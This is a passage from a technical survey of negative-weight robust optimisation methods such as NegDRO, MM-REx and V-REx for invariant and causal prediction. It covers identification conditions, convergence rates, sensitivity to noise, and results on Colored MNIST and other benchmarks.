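| Iterations | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε²⁰ |

Halving ε multiplies the required number of iterations by 16 in one case and by about a million in the other. Wang and colleagues say that the slower rates may not be optimal, and their experiments show no sign of such extreme increases.

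### Matching gradients instead of risks

The same model permits a simpler estimator. Causal Dantzig, introduced by Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen in 2019, requires what Yang and colleagues describe as an invariant expected product of each covariate and the prediction residual. Since the shifts are uncorrelated with η_Y, the vector E_e[X(Y − β*ᵀX)] is the same in every environment. Subtracting it for one environment from that for another gives a linear system,

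(G_1 − G_2)β* = E_1[XY] − E_2[XY].

If G_1 − G_2 is invertible, the solution is β*, although the matrix may have both positive and negative eigenvalues. In the example with three covariances, D_1 − D_2 = diag(3, 3, −3) is invertible, so Causal Dantzig recovers the causal effect by solving one linear system, even though F_γ is nonconvex.

More generally, we can require the gradients of all m risks to agree at once, by minimising

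Σ_e ‖∇R_e(b) − ∇R̄(b)‖².

The gradients are linear in b, so this is ordinary least squares and always convex. Its only minimiser is β* unless some nonzero u makes D_e u the same in every environment. Such a u would also make uᵀD_e u the same in every environment, and then β* would not be the only predictor with equal risks. Gradient matching therefore identifies β* whenever equal risks do, and sometimes when they don't, as with the three environments that each shift a single covariate. Its error is of order n^(−1/2) for a fixed number of covariates, because the gradient differences are linear in u, not quadratic.

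When the shifts cover every direction well, NegDRO's nonconvex objective is manageable, but a convex objective solves the same problem with a better rate, which weakens the case for NegDRO. NegDRO is more useful when some directions have little or no shift, so that G_1 − G_2 is singular or nearly so.

Wang and colleagues test such cases with two environments, four covariates and 10,000 samples in each environment. X₂ is the only cause of Y, and X₃ is the only direct effect of Y. Environment 1 has no shifts. In environment 2, X₃ always has a random shift of variance 2, and the other three covariates have no shift ("limited"), shifts of variance 0.01 ("weak") or shifts of variance 0.25 ("strong"). Averaged over 200 simulations, NegDRO came close to β* in all three settings as γ grew. Causal Dantzig was accurate only under strong shifts. DRIG, with a large tuning parameter, was also accurate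 under strong shifts, but in the other two settings it moved away from β* as the parameter increased.

Wang and colleagues attribute DRIG's failure to the lack of a reference environment with strictly weaker shifts in every direction. But the ordering in Shen and colleagues allows ties, and environment 1 satisfies it in all three settings. If the risks were known exactly, environment 2 would dominate, so NegDRO and DRIG would again have the same objective up to the scale of the tuning parameter, and both would approach β*.

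Sampling error is a more likely explanation. With 10,000 samples per environment, the difference between two sample variances of a standard normal variable has a standard error of 0.02. A weak shift of variance 0.01 is half this size, and a strong shift of 0.25 is more than twelve times as large. Multiplying the error by a parameter of 60 gives 1.2, which outweighs the reference risk's curvature of 1 in an unshifted direction. The DRIG objective with a fixed reference can then curve downward without limit. In NegDRO, the adversary switches to the other environment when this happens, so the objective never falls below the average risk. Maximising over negative weights thus protects an analyst who is unsure which environment is noisier.

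### Comparison with searches over subsets

Other methods look for a subset of covariates whose relation to Y is stable. Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, runs regressions on every subset and tests each for invariance. Environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), a 2023 method by Fan, Fang, Gu and Zhang, minimises

Σ_e R_e(b) + κ Σ_{j: b_j ≠ 0} Σ_e (E_e[(Y − bᵀX)X_j])²

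with a penalty parameter κ. The penalty applies to each covariate that the predictor uses and is zero only if the prediction error is uncorrelated with that covariate in every environment. An effect of Y usually fails this test somewhere. Because the penalty on a covariate switches on as soon as its coefficient is nonzero, an exact solution requires going through the subsets. There are about a million subsets of 20 covariates and 34 million of 25.

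Gu and colleagues note that both methods rely on exponential-time algorithms, and their NP-hardness result suggests that this is hard to avoid for this kind of invariance. NegDRO avoids it by using a different kind of invariance and restricting how the environments may differ. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2025) extends the search for a stable set of covariates to nonlinear regression. It turns the search into a minimax problem, replaces the choice to include or exclude each covariate with a smooth random approximation, and applies gradient descent-ascent.

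The main simulation in Wang and colleagues compares NegDRO with ICP, EILLS, Causal Dantzig, DRIG and average-risk training. There are four environments with 5,000 samples each, and between 5 and 120 covariates. X₁ and X₃ are the direct causes of Y, each with an effect of 1, and X₄ and X₅ are effects of Y. Any covariates beyond the first five are pure noise and have no shifts. The first five have a different kind of shift in each environment:

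- no shift;
- independent random shifts of variance 9;
- fixed shifts of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3;
- small random shifts between −0.5 and 0.5.

The fixed shifts all act along one direction of u, where their second moment is 22.5, so the third environment is the worst in that direction. The third environment has no shift in the orthogonal directions, and the objective curves downward in some of them once γ exceeds about 0.11. The simulation used γ = 20, so it tests the nonconvex case.

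Averaged over 200 runs, NegDRO stayed close to β* at every number of covariates. EILLS was more accurate with 5 to 20 covariates but reached the 30-minute time limit at 25. ICP reached the limit at 20 and was inaccurate with fewer because it tends to leave out causes that it can't confirm. Causal Dantzig and DRIG did well with five covariates but failed with more, when some covariates had no shifts.

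Wang and colleagues gave most of the competing methods an advantage by choosing the tuning setting whose estimate came closest to the true β*, which no analyst could do in practice, while NegDRO used a fixed γ. However, the data favoured NegDRO, since every simulation follows a linear model with additive shifts. The results support using an exact subset search for a problem with 15 covariates and no hidden confounders. For 100 covariates with partial shifts, NegDRO was the only method in the comparison that both finished and gave an accurate answer.

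### What happens when the assumptions fail

The conclusion is sensitive to changes in the outcome noise. Return to the example with three covariances and h = 0, and suppose that Y is measured in environment 3 with an independent error of variance v. The risk there rises by v for every predictor. Near the causal predictor, environment 3 is now the worst, and

F_γ(b) = σ² + (1 + 2γ)v + (2 − γ)‖u‖².

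For γ > 2 this curves downward in every direction, so the causal predictor is a local *maximum*. The global minimisers satisfy u₁² + u₂² = v and u₃² = v, so they lie √(2v) from the causal predictor. If σ² = 1 and v = 0.01, a 1% increase in the outcome noise causes an error of 0.14, and raising γ further doesn't reduce that error. Average-risk training and group DRO both give the exact causal predictor in this example.

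The square root appears here, as in the n^(−1/4) rate, because risk differences are a weak signal close to β*. Gradient matching doesn't have this problem here, because measurement error in Y that is independent of the covariates does not change any gradient. If the extra error is in environment 1 or 2 instead, no predictor has equal risks in all three environments.

It is just as important that the shifts are additive. In Arjovsky's regression example, the changing coefficient k alters both the linear and quadratic parts of the risk, so the linear terms no longer cancel when the adversary compares environments. As γ grows, the path of local minima can therefore approach (2, 0) instead of the causal predictor.

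The proof also depends on linearity. Step 1 recovers the quadratic part of the objective from the slope in the single direction towards β*, which is possible only because the risk is quadratic in b. Yang and colleagues keep equal risk as a target for nonlinear predictors, but they create the environments by reweighting the examples in a single dataset according to a predictor's own output. The predictor's risk stays the same under every such reweighting exactly when its mean squared error is the same at every predicted value. The causal function meets this condition if the noise in Y is independent of the function's value, but other functions may meet it too, so Yang and colleagues need a separate orthogonality condition to identify the causal one.

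## Negative weights with neural networks

Unlike the squared-loss risk of a linear predictor, a neural network's risk is usually nonconvex in its parameters θ even with one environment. For instance, swapping two hidden units gives a network with the same risk, but averaging the original and swapped parameter vectors usually gives a higher risk. The objective is therefore usually nonconvex even without negative weights, but negative weights still change the direction of each training step.

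### Gradient ascent on the easier environments

Let g_e be the gradient of R_e(θ) and ḡ the average of these gradients over the environments. While environment e is the worst, the gradient of F_γ is

g_e + γm(g_e − ḡ).

The first term is the group DRO gradient. The second term vanishes if all the gradients agree, and otherwise exaggerates the disagreement.

When there are two environments and environment 1 is the worse one, a training step moves θ along −(1 + γ)g₁ + γg₂, which combines descent on R₁ with ascent on R₂. If the two gradients have equal length, a small step raises R₂ whenever the cosine of the angle between them is below γ/(1 + γ). The angle must exceed 60° at γ = 1, but only about 25° at γ = 10.

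Negative weights also amplify sampling noise. If each gradient comes from a separate random batch, with independent noise of the same variance, the noise variance of the step is 10 times that of average-risk training at γ = 1 and 442 times at γ = 10.

The ascent is self-limiting because the two environments exchange weights once R₂ exceeds R₁. This exchange changes each weight by 1 + 2γ in a single step.

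### The gradient near equal risk

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues compare MM-REx and V-REx by plotting their gradients with R₁ and R₂ as axes. The MM-REx gradient is constant on each side of the diagonal R₁ = R₂ and jumps across it. The V-REx gradient changes direction smoothly, and descending it from a point on the diagonal lowers both risks equally. The table gives the weights on the two environments, with the V-REx weights rescaled to sum to 1.

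| R₁ − R₂ | MM-REx, γ = 1 | V-REx, β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2, −1 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| 0.02 | 2, −1 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| 0.002 | 2, −1 | 0.51, 0.49 |
| −0.002 | −1, 2 | 0.49, 0.51 |
| −0.02 | −1, 2 | 0.4, 0.6 |

For large γ, an MM-REx step of size η changes the gap between the risks by about ηγ‖g₁ − g₂‖², however small the gap is. Training therefore overshoots the diagonal, where the risks are equal, and bounces back unless the step size shrinks as γ grows. With V-REx, the correction is proportional to the gap, so it shrinks as the risks approach each other. V-REx still needs small steps, because if ηβ‖g₁ − g₂‖² exceeds 4, each correction overshoots by more than the last.

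Krueger and colleagues expected V-REx to be the more practical method because it is simple to implement and did better in their experiments. They thought its smoother gradients might explain the better results. MM-REx also had larger standard errors in versions of the Colored MNIST task with unbalanced classes, digits or colours, which is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it.

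### Colored MNIST

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced the method of that name (IRM) and the Colored MNIST task. IRM looks for features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. The practical version penalises the gradient of each environment's risk with respect to a multiplier on the network's output.

The digits 0–4 form one class and 5–9 the other, and a random 25% of the labels are wrong, which is why shape alone gives at most 75% accuracy. Colour does better in the two training environments (80% and 90%) but fails at test time (10%). The test accuracies were:

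| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| V-REx | 68.7% |
| IRM | 66.9% |
| MM-REx | 66.1% |
| Group DRO | 22.3% |
| Average-risk training | 17.1% |
| Average-risk training on images without colour | 73.0% |

MM-REx and group DRO differ only in the bound on the weights, so the 44-point difference between them is good evidence that negative weights can matter. The order of the top three means little, because IRM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.5 points over ten runs. All three also relied on settings that the researchers had tuned on the test environment, which isn't possible when the shift is unknown.

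With unlimited data and cross-entropy loss, the objective has the right global minimum on this task. If γ is at least 3, the adversary can give weight 4 to the first environment and −3 to the second. Colour then agrees with the label 4 × 80% − 3 × 90% = 50% of the time, so it carries no information about the label. The best predictor of any form under these weights uses only shape and gives 75% probability to the class that the shape indicates. Its risk is 0.56 in both environments, so F_γ is also 0.56, and no other predictor has a lower weighted risk. It is therefore the best predictor with equal risks, which is the target of V-REx for large β. If a network fails on Colored MNIST under a strong penalty, the cause must be the optimiser, the network's architecture or the finite training set.

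### Learning features under a penalty

The timing of the penalty was critical. Krueger and colleagues got their best results by training for about 100 epochs (passes through the data) and then sharply increasing the penalty's relative weight. A strong penalty from the start pushes the network towards a constant prediction, which has the same risk in both environments and so incurs no penalty. If the increase comes too late, the network has already begun to memorise the training images. They suggested raising the penalty when overfitting begins, but had tested this only on Colored MNIST.

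*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) gives a partial explanation, using a model whose prediction depends on the product of two weights, like a very small two-layer network. If both weights have size r, the average risk changes in proportion to r² near zero. The variance penalty grows only in proportion to r⁴ if the zero-weight model has the same risk in every environment, as it does on Colored MNIST. So the penalty hardly affects which features the network learns at the very start. With a large β, the penalty becomes strong while the weights are still small, which fits the drift towards constant predictions.

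Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tested nine penalised methods on Colored MNIST, including V-REx and IRM. From random initialisation, all nine failed at each of five penalty strengths. Pretraining with the average risk helped, but too much pretraining could lower the final accuracy by more than 20 points.

To fix this, they first built a varied set of features. They trained a network, split the images by whether it classified them correctly, and trained a second network to do well on both groups. They then trained a single network to reproduce the outputs of both networks, and used its internal features as the starting point. The accuracies below also come from settings tuned on the test set.

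| Starting point | V-REx | Average-risk training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 27.3% |
| Average-risk pretraining | 69.3% | 27.3% |
| Rich features | 70.3% | 43.4% |
| Rich features, kept fixed | 69.9% | 35.6% |

With the features fixed, only the last layer is left to train, and each environment's risk is convex in that layer's weights. Negative environment weights are then again the only source of nonconvexity, and V-REx comes within about two points of the 72.1% reached by a network trained without colour. Average-risk training on the same features reaches only 35.6%, so the penalty still helps. However, V-REx can't reliably find the features from a random start.

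Zhang and colleagues also started six of the methods, including V-REx, from a network that had learned only shape. Even at the highest penalty strength, training moved the networks back towards using colour. The researchers suggest that the penalties may be too weak, or that wrong solutions may also satisfy them.

For V-REx, a weak penalty alone is an unlikely explanation. The variance penalty has no gradient when the risks are equal, so the network begins to move towards colour. But with unlimited data and β = 100,000, the penalty would stop this movement when the risks differed by about 0.0001, long before the movement affected accuracy. With a finite training set, the network could instead use colour and close the remaining gap between the risks by memorising some of the images.

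### When equal risk is the wrong target

A better optimiser would make the problem of memorisation worse. As with group DRO, a network that fits every training example perfectly brings the objective down to zero, its lowest possible value, whatever features it uses and whatever the value of γ. Krueger and colleagues saw this happen on Colored MNIST, where training on average risk alone eventually made the V-REx and IRM penalties almost vanish. Finding the global minimum of F_γ therefore does not help a network that can memorise its training set, and success depends on regularisation or early stopping.

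Unequal noise in the response makes F_γ misleading in classification, as in the earlier linear examples, even with unlimited data. Suppose the second Colored MNIST environment had wrong labels on 15% of its images instead of 25%. A rule based on shape would have error rates of 25% and 15% in the two environments, and a rule based on colour would have 20% and 10%. Both rules have a gap of ten points between environments, so F_γ is five points lower for the colour rule at every γ.

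Krueger and colleagues observed a failure of this kind in linear models, where the difficulties of training a deep network don't arise. The response had ten causes and ten effects, and the data came from three training environments. When only the noise in the effects varied between environments, their method's mean squared error on the effects' coefficients was 0.008, against 0.001 for IRM. When the noise in the response varied instead, the error was 19.2 for their method and 0.10 for IRM. Subtracting the variance of the response from each risk reduced their method's error in the second case from 19.2 to 1.04, but raised it in the first from 0.008 to 1.42.

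IRM works better because it requires only that the expected response, given the features, be the same in every environment. The noise around that expectation can vary.

### Benchmarks and later methods

Colored MNIST is an artificial task, and early results on more natural data were much weaker. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark suite with seven datasets and fourteen algorithms. Under equal conditions, no algorithm beat average-risk training by more than one point. When Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx on DomainBed, it performed about as well as average-risk training.

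Their other experiments show how much tuning can matter. On VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources, V-REx beat average-risk training by 1.7 points, but they had chosen its settings by test accuracy. With the same settings on PACS, which includes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the advantage was 0.5 points. On 20 tasks of predicting changes in company value, with each year as an environment, the two methods did not differ significantly on average. V-REx did clearly better in simulated control tasks, but there they had added misleading inputs whose scale changed between environments.

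These benchmarks don't show whether the optimiser or the criterion is at fault, but an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on Camelyon17 is more informative. The task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. They tuned the methods on held-out images from the training hospitals. Average-risk training reached 66.6% accuracy, and V-REx after ordinary pretraining reached 69.1%, with standard deviations of 8 to 10 points over five runs. With fixed rich features, average-risk training reached 78.2% and V-REx 77.9%. Only a linear layer remained to train, so poor optimisation is unlikely to explain why V-REx did no better than average-risk training. The richer features improved accuracy substantially, but the equal-risk penalty seems to have added nothing.

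More recent methods have mostly changed what the adversary can choose or which quantity the penalty applies to. Jeong, Kahng and Kim warned in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) that simply enlarging the adversary's set can make a model too pessimistic. Their method keeps the weights nonnegative but gives the network a separate final layer for each environment, and lets the adversary choose among all pairings of layers and environments. It reached 86.3% worst-group accuracy on the bird images from Sagawa and colleagues, compared with 84.1% for group DRO, but the difference is about the size of the variation between runs.

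Variance penalties are also used to train language models. *RVPO* (2026) penalises variance across several reward objectives instead of across environments. In a medical test with a 7-billion-parameter model, performance rose and fell irregularly as the penalty coefficient increased. Each setting had only one run, so some of this variation may be chance.

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) present the closest successor to MM-REx in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*. They apply the same bounded negative weights to IRM's gradient penalty instead of the risks, and also offer a variance version. They report better accuracy and calibration than existing IRM variants on synthetic data and four image datasets.

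Negative weights correspond to extrapolated environments only if the penalty is linear in the data distribution. IRM's penalty is not linear because it squares an average gradient, so Yoshida and Slavakis square the gradient for each example before averaging. Under squared loss with independent noise of variance σ² in the response, the original penalty is zero at the causal predictor f for any σ², but the new penalty is 4σ²E[f(X)²]. The new penalty is therefore larger in noisier environments, and differences in noise can again affect the adversary's weights even when the causal relation does not vary.
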